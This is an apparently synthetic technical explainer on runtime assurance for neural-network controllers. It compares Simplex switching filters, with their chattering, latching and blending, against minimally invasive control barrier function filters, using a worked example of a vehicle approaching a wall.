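# Switching to a backup controller or minimally changing each command: two designs for runtime assurance of learned controllers

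## Runtime assurance between a learned controller and the machine

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the machine's state, such as its position, speed or angle, and sets the next command for the motors, brakes or control surfaces. Engineers now often train a neural network as the controller, because a trained network can manage tasks for which nobody has a good formula. However, they cannot say in advance how it will behave in every situation. Runtime assurance lets them use such a controller anyway by placing a checked layer between it and the machine. This layer examines each command while the machine runs and overrides it when necessary for safety. The unverified controller is called the primary controller.

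The primary controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without an explanation of why the pilot was flying into the ground, and a layer around a neural network can likewise work without an explanation of the network's behavior.

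### Why engineers check the layer and leave the network alone

Verifying a controller before the machine runs means proving that no starting state in a given range leads to a forbidden one. This is difficult for a neural network because each command changes the state, the new state becomes the network's next input, and the proof has to follow this loop for every possible starting state at once. Closed-loop reachability analysis does this one time step at a time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes the method as propagating sets of possible states through the controller and the dynamics.

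Computing those sets exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics with a neural controller, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, so the tools compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain the true ones. Each step then starts from the previous step's oversized set. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that the resulting errors compounded rapidly (the "wrapping effect") when tools simply chained the network's analysis to that of the dynamics. If an oversized set touches a forbidden state, the analysis is inconclusive, because the real system may still be safe.

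Simulating many sample runs scales far better, and industry relies on it, but *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that it gives no formal guarantee. This matters in commercial aviation, where, according to Hobbs and colleagues, "extremely improbable" means a probability of one in a billion. No test programme flies long enough to demonstrate a probability that low.

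*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six formal tools on twelve standard problems with two to twelve state variables. Eight of the problems have a safety or goal requirement that holds. The best tool, the paper's own, certified six of these eight, and no tool certified the other two. One of those two was a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, followed for five simulated seconds. The other was a spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables and linear dynamics, so size alone does not explain the failures.

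The successes are narrow too. Four tools certified a simple model of a car for ten simulated seconds, for starting states within a square 0.05 units wide, and took between 13 seconds and about four and a half hours to do so. The tools are getting faster, so these results will become outdated. But each certificate covers only one network over one finite period, and it no longer applies if the network is retrained.

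With a checked layer between the learned controller and the machine, the safety proof can cover the layer instead of the controller. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this proof does not become harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the primary controller changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this as separating the safety guarantee from whatever generates the commands. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the layer's purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority, so that high-performance behaviour continues only while the conditions behind the safety argument hold.

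A runtime assurance layer adds components that can fail and means certifiers will want to see more evidence. Where security matters, it also adds another point of attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one wherever a simple controller would do the job, and they do not regard it as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

### From desired command to assured command

At every control step, the layer receives the machine's current state x and the primary controller's latest command, usually called the desired command, u_des. It maps the pair (x, u_des) to the actual or assured command, u_act, which is the only command sent to the machine. Sensors then measure the machine's new state and send the measurement to both the primary controller and the layer.

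Hobbs and colleagues give the function two objectives. It must keep the system within its safety limits and, as far as that allows, keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. With a good primary controller, the two commands are usually identical. The actuators must also be able to carry out the output command, because a guarantee that assumes stronger brakes than the vehicle has does not hold for that vehicle.

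The safety guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the runtime assurance layer knows the machine's true state, and *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, explicitly assumes direct measurements of it. The second is that the layer has an adequate model of how the machine responds to commands. If the real machine differs too much from the model, the guarantee fails, although designers can include bounded disturbances in the model and prove safety against all of them.

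### Why a safe state now is not enough

Safety rules usually concern the state at a given moment. Hobbs and colleagues write each rule as a function φ of the state, and φ must stay at or above zero. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, for example, then φ = distance − 30. The states that satisfy every rule form the constraint set.

A layer that only checked for membership of this set would step in too late. A car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour is still in the set when it is two feet away, but by then it can't avoid the crash. Wabersich and colleagues make the same point with steering. If the wheel is wrong for a fraction of a second, the car is still on the road, but it may already be unable to stay on it. Unsafe commands typically cause harm this way, by putting the system in a state that no later command can correct.

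The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the system can stay within the constraint set forever, using only commands the actuators can deliver. Engineers use forward invariance to show that a set is safe in this sense. A set is forward invariant under a given control law if a system that starts inside it never leaves. If such a set lies wholly within the constraint set, a system that starts in it will always satisfy the constraints under that control law, so engineers don't have to check each trajectory.

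Invariance always refers to some control law, and the learned controller is a poor candidate. Designers usually find invariant sets with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never rises under the controller, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that such functions are hard to find for learned controllers. Designers therefore use a backup controller, a simpler one designed only to keep the system safe when it starts in a known set of states. It might brake a car to a stop, or fly a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, in a safe circle.

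A set proved safe with one particular backup controller may be smaller than the largest possible safe set, called the viability kernel. The primary controller is then kept out of states where it could have operated safely.

### A vehicle driven towards a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a vehicle on a straight line that has a wall at position 0. The vehicle's position x₁ is negative before the wall, and its speed towards the wall is x₂. The command u sets its acceleration, from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration towards the wall). The units can be read as metres and seconds. The only rule is that the vehicle must not pass the wall, so the constraint set contains every state with x₁ ≤ 0, at any speed.

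Suppose the backup controller always brakes fully. A vehicle with speed x₂ then stops after x₂ seconds, at an average speed of x₂/2, and so covers x₂²/2 metres. It has −x₁ metres left before the wall. It stops in time exactly when −x₁ ≥ x₂²/2, or, after doubling both sides and rearranging,

h = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

For a vehicle moving towards the wall, h is twice the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. A vehicle that is standing still or backing away is safe as long as x₁ ≤ 0. The highest safe speed towards the wall is √(−2x₁), or 2 metres per second at 2 metres from the wall.

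| Position x₁ | Speed x₂ | Braking distance | h | Outcome under full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | stops 1.5 m before the wall |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | stops at the wall, touching it at zero speed |
| −2 | 3 | 4.5 | −5 | hits the wall after 0.76 s at 2.24 m/s |

All three states lie in the constraint set, two metres from the wall. In the last one, the vehicle has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. Any other permitted command brakes less hard than full braking, so at every later moment the vehicle would be at least as fast and at least as near the wall. For the same reason, no better backup controller could enlarge the safe set. Here, unusually, the set that the engineer can prove safe is the viability kernel itself.

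Full braking also keeps the set h ≥ 0 forward invariant. While the vehicle approaches the wall, h stays constant because −2x₁ and x₂² shrink at the same rate. For example, a vehicle that starts at x₁ = −2 with speed 1 and brakes for half a second reaches x₁ = −1.625 with speed 0.5, so h = 3.25 − 0.25 = 3, the same as at the start. A state with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0 until the vehicle stops. If the same command continues, the vehicle backs away from the wall.

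A learned controller can make a collision certain with one bad command. Suppose the vehicle is two metres from the wall at speed 1.9, so h = 4 − 3.61 = 0.39 and the state is safe. If the controller commands full acceleration for a tenth of a second, the vehicle moves to −1.805 and reaches speed 2, and h falls to 3.61 − 4 = −0.39. A collision is then certain, although the wall is still 1.8 metres away. If the controller had held its speed for that tenth of a second, h would have ended at 0.01, which is only just safe. A layer that checked only the present state would have approved both commands, so the layer has to check where each command would take the vehicle from that state.

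### A formula or a simulation

The wall example has an explicit safe set, meaning that someone worked out a formula h for it beforehand. At run time the layer evaluates h at the current state and checks its sign. For most machines, such a formula is harder to find. For complex systems with many state variables, the search may be intractable, and even a formula that is found can describe a set far smaller than necessary.

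Wabersich and colleagues balance an inverted pendulum under limits on its angle and angular speed, and derive an elliptical safe set from a standard linear feedback controller. Their published numbers imply that the ellipse covers about 17 per cent of the constraint set. No controller could keep the pendulum within the limits from some of the remaining states, but Wabersich and colleagues themselves call the resulting filter conservative.

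An implicit safe set has no formula, so the layer tests a state by simulating the backup controller from it. The layer accepts the state if the simulated path stays within the constraint set and ends in the backup set, a small region already known to be safe. For the wall, Hobbs and colleagues use a backup set of all states in which the vehicle has not passed the wall and is standing still or moving away from it. From position −2 and speed 1.9, simulated braking stops the vehicle 0.195 metres short of the wall, so the layer accepts the state. From −1.805 and speed 2, the path runs through the wall, so the layer rejects the state. The formula gives the same results for both states.

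A simulation that is too short can reject safe states. For example, a vehicle at −2 with speed 1.5 would stop with 0.875 metres to spare, but a one-second simulation ends while it is still moving at 0.5, outside the backup set, so the layer rejects the state. Simulating for longer recovers such states but takes more computing, and the prediction grows more sensitive to noise and model errors. The computer also tests the path only at separate instants, so the system could in principle break a rule between two of them. Finer steps or a safety margin deal with this in practice. The advantage of simulation is that when the surroundings change, the engineer can update the simulation instead of deriving a new set.

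The terms explicit and implicit describe how the layer recognises danger, not how it responds. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) treat recognition and response as separate choices and build all four combinations for a docking spacecraft.

### Two ways to override a command

A switching filter, known as Simplex, either passes the primary controller's command unchanged or replaces it with the backup controller's. A minimally invasive filter sends the permitted command closest to the primary controller's, using a barrier condition or a short plan to determine which commands are permitted.

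Both designs can keep the vehicle from hitting the wall. They may differ in how smoothly the command changes when the layer intervenes, how much of the primary controller's behaviour is preserved, and what someone has to prove before a certifier will trust the result. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds computing load to the comparison, which can decide the choice on a small onboard processor before the other differences are considered.

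## Switching between two controllers, and the chattering it causes

Engineers first used the Simplex design to upgrade control software on systems that were already running, according to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025). The new software was the primary controller, and a simpler, proven controller was the backup. Much of the literature calls these the "advanced" and "baseline" controllers, and calls the part that chooses between them the switching logic.

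### Predict one step, then pass or replace

Hobbs and colleagues write the simplest version as a short algorithm, the region-based Simplex filter. The engineer supplies a model F, which gives the next state from the present state and command, a safe set S within the constraint set, and a backup controller under which S is forward invariant. At every control step the filter then does the following:

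1. It computes the candidate state x_cand = F(x, u_des), the state that the machine would reach if the desired command went through.
2. It tests whether x_cand lies in S.
3. If so, it sends u_des unchanged. If not, it sends the backup controller's command for the present state x.

The proof that the machine never leaves S takes two lines. Suppose the present state is in S.

- If x_cand is in S, the filter sends u_des, the next state is x_cand, and so the next state is in S.
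- If x_cand is outside S, the filter sends the backup command, and the next state is in S because S is forward invariant under the backup controller.

A machine that starts in S therefore stays in S at every step. Since S lies within the constraint set, the machine also satisfies the constraints at every step.

The proof holds for any primary controller, but it requires that F be correct, that the system start inside S, and that S be forward invariant when each command is held for the filter's step length. Looking one step ahead is enough because once the system is in S, the backup controller can keep it there.

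Engineers often run the test against a slightly smaller set and call the gap between the two sets a buffer. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller that brings the machine from the buffer back into the smaller set, so that the machine can recover from an unexpected push.

### Finding the set and the test

To find the safe set S, Yang, Islam and colleagues use a barrier certificate in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. This is a function B of the state that is positive at every forbidden state, zero or negative at every permitted starting state, and never increases while the backup controller is in charge. If B is zero or negative when the backup controller takes over, the machine cannot reach a forbidden state, because B would have to increase on the way. The states with B ≤ 0 can therefore serve as S.

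In the wall example, B = −h = 2x₁ + x₂² is a barrier certificate. It is positive wherever the vehicle has passed the wall, because x₁ is positive there, and it stays constant under full braking, as h does.

The switching logic of Yang and colleagues also covers the time between two samples, which the two-line proof leaves out. In each decision period, it computes all the states the machine could reach under the current command, during the period and at its end. The primary controller stays in charge only if none of the states during the period is forbidden and all the end states are recoverable. This calculation has to finish within the period. If the computer is too slow for this, Yang and colleagues suggest computing tables in advance, using pessimistic assumptions about the primary controller's commands, and they accept that the logic will then switch earlier than necessary.

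Barrier-based Simplex replaces the calculation with a threshold. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching condition automatically from a Taylor expansion of the certificate, a series that estimates how far its value can move before the next decision. For the vehicle the series is short and exact. Under full throttle, h falls at the rate 4x₂, and x₂ itself grows at the rate 1, so after 0.1 seconds h has fallen by 0.4x₂ + 0.02. The filter can therefore pass a full-throttle command whenever

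h ≥ 0.4x₂ + 0.02.

For most machines the series does not stop after two terms, and the designer has to bound what is left over.

Damare and colleagues tested the method on a microgrid, a small local power network, with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the primary controller. They report that the system stayed safe when an adversary attacked the neural network. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025) extends the method to machines with several modes of operation and to approximate models with a known error bound. In the paper's experiments on an industry-standard power-system simulator, the backup controller took over, on average, only a few control periods before the unsafe primary controller would have broken a rule.

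Maderbacher and colleagues attribute needless switches to errors that accumulate in verification tools and shrink the set of states counted as recoverable. They enlarge this set while the machine runs. When the primary controller proposes a command that would leave the set, the backup controller takes over as usual, and the computer then analyses the state that the command would have produced. If the backup controller is safe from that state, the computer adds the state to the set, and the logic will not interfere there again. If not, the computer searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the set. This method requires more verification at run time, but the amount falls as the set grows to cover the states that this particular primary controller visits.

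Hamilton-Jacobi reachability aims to find the largest possible safe set, the viability kernel, directly by solving an equation over a grid of states. The solution also gives a command that keeps the machine inside the kernel from each point on its boundary. The switching rule is called least restrictive because the primary controller may do anything in the interior and the safety command applies only on the boundary. Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) report in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* that the grid usually limits such methods to fewer than four state variables in practice. They apply the same rule to sets built from ellipsoids instead.

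In the wall example, an ideal least-restrictive filter would allow full throttle from 1.75 metres out until h reached zero, 1.32 seconds later and 0.875 metres from the wall. The vehicle would then brake along the boundary and stop just touching the wall. A digital filter acts only at fixed instants, which are unlikely to fall exactly when the vehicle reaches the boundary, so it has to intervene slightly inside it.

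### The vehicle at ten commands a second

Hobbs and colleagues simulate the region-based filter on this vehicle, which starts at rest 1.75 metres from the wall. The filter acts ten times a second. The primary controller always requests full throttle, and the backup controller always brakes fully.

Readers can check the run by hand from how each command changes the state in one 0.1-second step. Full throttle raises the speed by 0.1, moves the vehicle forward by 0.1x₂ + 0.005, and lowers h by 0.4x₂ + 0.02. Full braking lowers the speed by 0.1, moves the vehicle forward by 0.1x₂ − 0.005, and leaves h unchanged.

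Initially, h = 3.5. After k throttle commands, the speed is 0.1k and h = 3.5 − 0.02k². Thirteen commands bring h down to 0.12, and a fourteenth would bring it to −0.42, so the filter blocks the fourteenth at t = 1.3 seconds. The vehicle is then 0.905 metres from the wall and moving at 1.3 metres per second. Under uninterrupted throttle, it would have reached the wall at 1.87 seconds, just under six control periods after the block.

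While the vehicle brakes, h stays at 0.12, so the filter will pass a throttle command again once 0.4x₂ + 0.02 is at most 0.12, which requires a speed of at most 0.25. The speed falls in steps of 0.1, so the filter keeps braking until the speed reaches 0.2, at t = 2.4 seconds. By then the vehicle is 8 centimetres from the wall.

| Time (s) | Position x₁ | Speed x₂ | h now | h after full throttle | Command sent |
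|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | −0.905 | 1.3 | 0.12 | −0.42 | brake |
| 2.3 | −0.105 | 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | brake |
| 2.4 | −0.080 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | throttle |
| 2.5 | −0.055 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.12 | brake |
| 2.6 | −0.030 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.08 | brake |
| 2.7 | −0.015 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.04 | brake |
| 2.8 | −0.010 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | throttle |
| 2.9 | −0.005 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.06 | brake |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | brake |
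| 3.1 | −0.005 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | throttle |
| 3.2 | −0.010 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | throttle |

The state at 3.2 seconds is the same as at 2.8 seconds, so the run repeats forever from here. Every 0.4 seconds the filter sends two full-throttle commands and two full-brake commands, and the vehicle moves back and forth within one centimetre of the wall. It never passes the wall, as the proof guarantees, but the command switches between full throttle and full brake five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour.

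At 2.8 seconds the predicted value of h is exactly zero, so a rounding error could reverse the filter's decision. If the filter rejects that command, the vehicle still settles into the same pattern of two throttle and two brake commands, but one centimetre further from the wall.

### Where the chattering comes from

The filter in this run is unlatched, meaning it hands control back as soon as the test allows. The primary controller's goal has not changed, so it drives the vehicle straight toward the boundary again. The filter can also send only one of two commands. A steady command of zero would hold the vehicle at the wall, but neither controller outputs zero, so the filter can only approximate it by alternating between 1 and −1.

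The chattering gets faster as the sampling rate rises. A filter that acted a hundred times a second would produce the same four-step cycle, but with a movement of a tenth of a millimetre and fifty jumps a second. Faster hardware therefore reduces the vehicle's movement but makes the brakes work harder.

Disturbances can cause switching well before the vehicle reaches the wall. Suppose a headwind starts at 1.3 seconds and slows the vehicle by an extra 0.2 metres per second squared, and the filter's model leaves it out. While braking, the vehicle slows faster than the model predicts, so h rises. The filter lets the throttle through after only half a second of braking, at 0.7 metres per second, and the vehicle heads for the boundary again.

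Kaynama and colleagues describe the same mechanism in general terms. If the arithmetic is exact and the disturbance is the worst the designer allowed for, their safety command holds the machine on the boundary and there is no chattering. When the disturbance is milder, the same command moves the machine back inside, the primary controller takes over, and the disturbance can then push the machine out again. The filter can therefore switch as fast as the disturbance changes. Small arithmetic errors can also cause chattering. In one of their simulations, with a random disturbance and a primary controller that always sent the same extreme command, the control signal chattered heavily at the start and only occasionally once the system had settled into a nearly periodic orbit.

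### What it costs

Hobbs and colleagues write that switching between controllers can wear actuators, interrupt other components on board, and make passengers uncomfortable, since they would notice a car that intervenes only by braking at full force.

Rapid switching can also drive the machine in ways that its model doesn't cover, which puts the proof in doubt. The wall model assumes that acceleration can jump from 1 to −1 instantly. If the brakes act one control period late, even the first switch fails. The throttle stays on until 1.4 seconds, when the vehicle is 0.77 metres from the wall and moving at 1.4 metres per second. It needs 0.98 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.65 metres per second.

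This effect can be large on real hardware. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger and colleagues put a Simplex filter on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path, and injected steering faults into the primary controller. In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the safe-set computation, looking one control period ahead kept the robot within 0.982 metres of its path. On the physical robot, the same one-step test let it stray between 5.4 and 11.4 metres.

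The simplified equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. The robot stayed within the limit in every configuration only when the filter looked fifteen periods (0.75 seconds) ahead. A longer look-ahead makes the filter switch earlier. The look-ahead length was also chosen from trial runs, so the proof no longer covers the step that makes the real robot safe. Jäger and colleagues hope to replace this tuning by including the missing effects in the offline verification.

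### Latching

A latched filter keeps the backup controller in charge until a release condition holds. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, for example, continues its roll and pull-up until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, though the pilot can interrupt it. Some latched systems wait for a human operator to reset them. Every latched filter has to store whether it has intervened, which adds an internal state that engineers must verify.

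The release condition matters a great deal. Suppose the filter brakes until the vehicle has stopped and then releases control. The vehicle first stops at 2.6 seconds, 6 centimetres from the wall. The throttle then pushes it forward again, the filter stops it again closer to the wall, and by 3.2 seconds it is back in the four-step cycle.

Now suppose the filter releases control only once the vehicle is reversing and at least one metre from the wall. The cycle becomes 2.8 seconds of braking and 2.8 seconds of throttle. The command jumps twice in 5.6 seconds, compared with 28 times under the unlatched filter, but the vehicle swings between 6 centimetres and 2.02 metres from the wall. The latch replaces rapid switching with a slow and much larger movement, and it prevents the primary controller from keeping the vehicle near the wall even when there is a good reason to.

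A backup controller that braked to a standstill and then held the vehicle there would help more here. The run in the table would end at 3.0 seconds with the vehicle parked at the wall. The filter would replace every further throttle command with zero but still allow commands to reverse. This works because a vehicle can stay parked at a wall, so it would not work for a fixed-wing aircraft near its minimum altitude, which cannot stop.

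Jäger and colleagues apply a kind of latch among several backup controllers. During a recovery, their filter may switch from one backup controller to another only if the new one recovers faster. Because there are finitely many backup controllers, the filter can switch only a finite number of times and cannot chatter among them. In simulation, this let the robot stray a little further from its path before the filter had to intervene. On the physical robot, with a ten-period look-ahead, using a pair of backup controllers led the robot to exceed the one-metre limit on two of three circular tracks, by 4 and 11 centimetres, while it stayed within the limit with either controller alone. Jäger and colleagues observed that the violations occurred when the filter switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery.

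### Hysteresis and minimum dwell times

Hysteresis uses two thresholds. The backup controller takes over at the first, and the learned controller regains control only after the machine has moved past the second, which is further inside the safe set. The gap between them prevents a small disturbance from switching the filter back and forth between controllers.

For this to work, the backup controller must move the machine inwards. Full braking in the wall example does not raise h. If the vehicle's filter were set to release control only when h reached 0.5, it would never release control, because h stays at 0.12 even as the vehicle reverses away from the wall at increasing speed. The engineer would have to base the release on the distance to the wall instead, or choose a backup controller that raises h.

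The delivery robot's backup controller steers it back towards its path, and the filter measures the remaining error with a Lyapunov function, which falls as the error shrinks. Control returns to the learned controller once the function drops below a chosen fraction of a certified limit. Jäger and colleagues prefer this to a fixed waiting time, which they consider conservative. However, varying the fraction between 0.8 and 1 had no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed. They explain that the region in which the backup controller can recover the robot is much larger than the region in which control returns, so there is a wide gap even without extra hysteresis.

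That gap reduces the time the primary controller spends in control. With the ten-period look-ahead and a single backup controller, the average intervention on the circular tracks lasted between 2 and nearly 9 seconds.

A minimum dwell time requires the filter to stay with each controller for a fixed period after every switch. Staying with the backup controller is always safe, and a dwell time there amounts to a latch that releases after a fixed time. A dwell time on the primary controller can cause a collision. Suppose the filter accepts the throttle command at 2.4 seconds and must then keep the primary controller active for half a second. The vehicle is 8 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.2 metres per second, and it hits the wall a quarter of a second later at 0.45 metres per second.

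Kaynama and colleagues reject dwell times for this kind of reason, writing that neither dwell times nor the other usual techniques against fast switching ensure safety with their controller. A designer can fix this by predicting the whole dwell period before handing control back. The filter would then return control later, and only where the machine can survive half a second of whatever the primary controller might do.

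### Blending the two commands

A blended filter changes gradually from one controller to the other. It sends

u_act = (1 − σ) u_des + σ u_b,

where u_b is the backup controller's command and σ is a weight that depends on the state. The weight is 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues mention such interpolation as one of several heuristics against chattering.

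Jäger and colleagues object that the two commands can cancel each other out or create resting points that neither controller was designed to have. They also consider it hard to prove that the blended system is safe. To get such a proof, a designer may have to bring in the backup controller earlier than necessary, which loses some of the performance the primary controller was meant to provide.

The vehicle is an example of this. Suppose the backup's weight σ rises linearly from 0 at h = 1 to 1 at h = 0, so σ = 1 − h between them. If the desired command is full throttle and the backup command is full braking, the blended command is 2h − 1. This is zero at h = 0.5, which for a vehicle at rest is a quarter of a metre from the wall. A vehicle at rest there would stay there, although throttle alone would drive it forward and the brakes alone would drive it back.

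A vehicle that starts at 1.75 metres does not stop at the quarter-metre point, because the model has no friction. It begins to ease off the throttle after 1.12 seconds, whereas the switching filter would have allowed full throttle for almost 0.2 seconds longer. It glides to within 6 millimetres of the wall, backs away to where it started, and repeats this forever. With a little drag, the swings would shrink towards the quarter-metre point. The motion is smooth and safe, but stopping a quarter of a metre short of the wall was not the goal.

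The 2013 result of Kaynama and colleagues is more favourable on safety, at least for linear systems. Their weight has the same shape, staying at 0 until the machine is a chosen fraction α of the way to the boundary of its ellipsoid, then rising evenly to 1 at the boundary. Their safety theorem allows any command the actuators can deliver while the machine is in the interior, and requires the safety command only at the boundary. The theorem covers the blend without a new proof, because in their setting a mixture of two deliverable commands is also deliverable, and at the boundary the mixture is the safety command alone. The command also no longer jumps when the filter changes mode.

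Kaynama and colleagues also argue that the blended system approaches the boundary ever more slowly and never reaches it, so it would take a larger arithmetic error to cause chattering. The vehicle behaves this way because h falls in the blending zone at the rate 4x₂h, which is proportional to h, and so never reaches zero. However, they call the method a heuristic and do not bound how much switching remains.

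This answers the objection about proof better than the objection about resting points. The blend is safe because it takes place entirely inside a set where every command is allowed. That reasoning does not obviously need the system to be linear, although linearity made the ellipsoids computable. But the argument depends on the command changing continuously, so a filter that holds each command for a tenth of a second would still have to predict where the blended command leads. The objection about resting points remains because a proof that the vehicle never hits the wall does not limit where else it may come to rest.

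Kaynama and colleagues tested the blend on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, under continual small random gusts. With only its standard controller, limited to what the motors could deliver, the quadrotor exceeded its flight limits after 1.8 seconds. With the safety layer, it stayed within them for the full two seconds that the precomputed sets covered, and the blend suppressed most of the chattering. They set α to 0.9, so the blend included the safety command only in the outermost part of each set. A higher value would have let the primary controller act alone in more of each set, but made the change to the safety command more abrupt.

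## Changing each command as little as possible with a barrier function

A blended filter mixes the desired command with the backup controller's command. A minimally invasive filter has no such fixed alternative, so it needs a rule for which commands are permitted at each moment. In this design, the rule limits how fast the safety function h may fall.

### From the boundary to the whole safe set

The idea goes back to a 1942 theorem by the mathematician Nagumo. The theorem concerns the set of states with h ≥ 0, and assumes that the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary, where h = 0. As Wabersich and colleagues state it, the set is forward invariant under a control law if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes over time. The motion there has to point into the set or along its edge. Only the boundary matters, because a machine that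 moves continuously cannot leave the set without passing through its boundary.

In the wall example, the position changes at the rate x₂ and the speed at the rate u, so

ḣ = −2x₂ − 2x₂u = −2x₂(1 + u).

When the vehicle is on the boundary and moving forward, ḣ ≥ 0 only if u = −1. Nagumo's condition therefore requires full braking there and does not restrict the command elsewhere.

A filter cannot use this condition on its own. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the boundary has no volume, so a digital filter will almost never measure a state exactly on it. In the run at ten commands a second, h would have gone from 0.12 at one reading to −0.42 at the next if the filter had not intervened, so a filter that acted only at h = 0 would never have acted. Wabersich and colleagues add that the theorem has no general counterpart for systems that move in discrete steps. Even a filter that measured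 the state continuously might switch infinitely often in a finite time (Zeno behaviour), and the theory does not cover such a command signal.

The remedy is a condition that applies everywhere in the safe set and becomes stricter towards the boundary:

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall quickly deep inside the set, where α(h) is large, but only slowly near the boundary. On the boundary, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition. Wabersich and colleagues compare the effect to braking.

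The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive number. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) is one of many papers that use it. The proof of safety is then short. If ḣ ≥ −γh, the product h·e^(γt) never decreases, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

If h starts at or above zero, it stays there.

The barrier certificates in the Simplex designs correspond to the stricter condition α = 0. According to Wabersich and colleagues, the first control barrier functions came with a controller of a fixed form, which left no place for a desired command. A later version added α and made the condition a constraint in an optimisation problem, which let engineers use it to filter any controller's commands.

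Some functions that look suitable as α do not guarantee safety. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, use the example of a state x that decreases at the constant rate 1, with h = x³. The state leaves the set x ≥ 0, yet ḣ = −3x² is zero at the boundary, so the inequality in Nagumo's theorem holds there. The only reason the theorem does not apply is that the gradient of h is also zero at that point.

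The barrier condition can fail in the same way. Inside the set, ḣ = −3h^(2/3), so the condition holds with α(h) = 3h^(2/3), which is increasing and zero at zero. A quantity falling at the rate 3h^(2/3) reaches zero in finite time and can continue below it, whereas one falling at the rate γh never reaches zero. Konda and colleagues show that the usable functions are exactly those for which a quantity w that starts at zero and changes at the rate −α(w) can never become negative. Wabersich and colleagues instead exclude the example by imposing the condition outside the set too, where α is negative and h would have to rise.

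### The nearest permitted command

The method assumes that the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force or torque usually does. Then ḣ has two parts,

ḣ = a(x) + b(x)·u,

where a is the change in h that would happen anyway and b measures how strongly each actuator affects h. For the vehicle, both are −2x₂. Control papers write them as the Lie derivatives L_f h and L_g h.

At every step the filter solves this problem:

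minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all commands u the actuators can deliver, subject to a(x) + b(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. The barrier condition divides the space of commands in two with a flat surface. The filter passes u_des unchanged if it is on the permitted side and otherwise moves it to the nearest permitted point. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls this a "minimally invasive projection problem".

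With a single barrier condition and no actuator limits, a formula replaces the solver. Let

ψ = a + b·u_des + α(h),

which is the margin by which the desired command satisfies the condition. Then

- if ψ ≥ 0, u_act = u_des;
- if ψ < 0, u_act = u_des − ψb/‖b‖².

The correction points in the direction b because a given change of command raises ḣ most in that direction, and it is just large enough to bring the margin up to zero. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) derives a formula of the same structure for a related stability condition, with zero in place of the desired command. The correction starts from zero as ψ passes through zero, so the command does not jump when the filter begins to act. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) proves this continuity for a more general version of the filter. The formula divides by ‖b‖², so it is undefined where the command has no influence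 on h.

When the vehicle is one metre from the wall at speed 1, with γ = 1 and full throttle requested, h = 2 − 1 = 1, ψ = −2 − 2 + 1 = −3 and b = −2. The correction is 3 × (−2)/4 = −1.5, so the filter sends 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is half braking.

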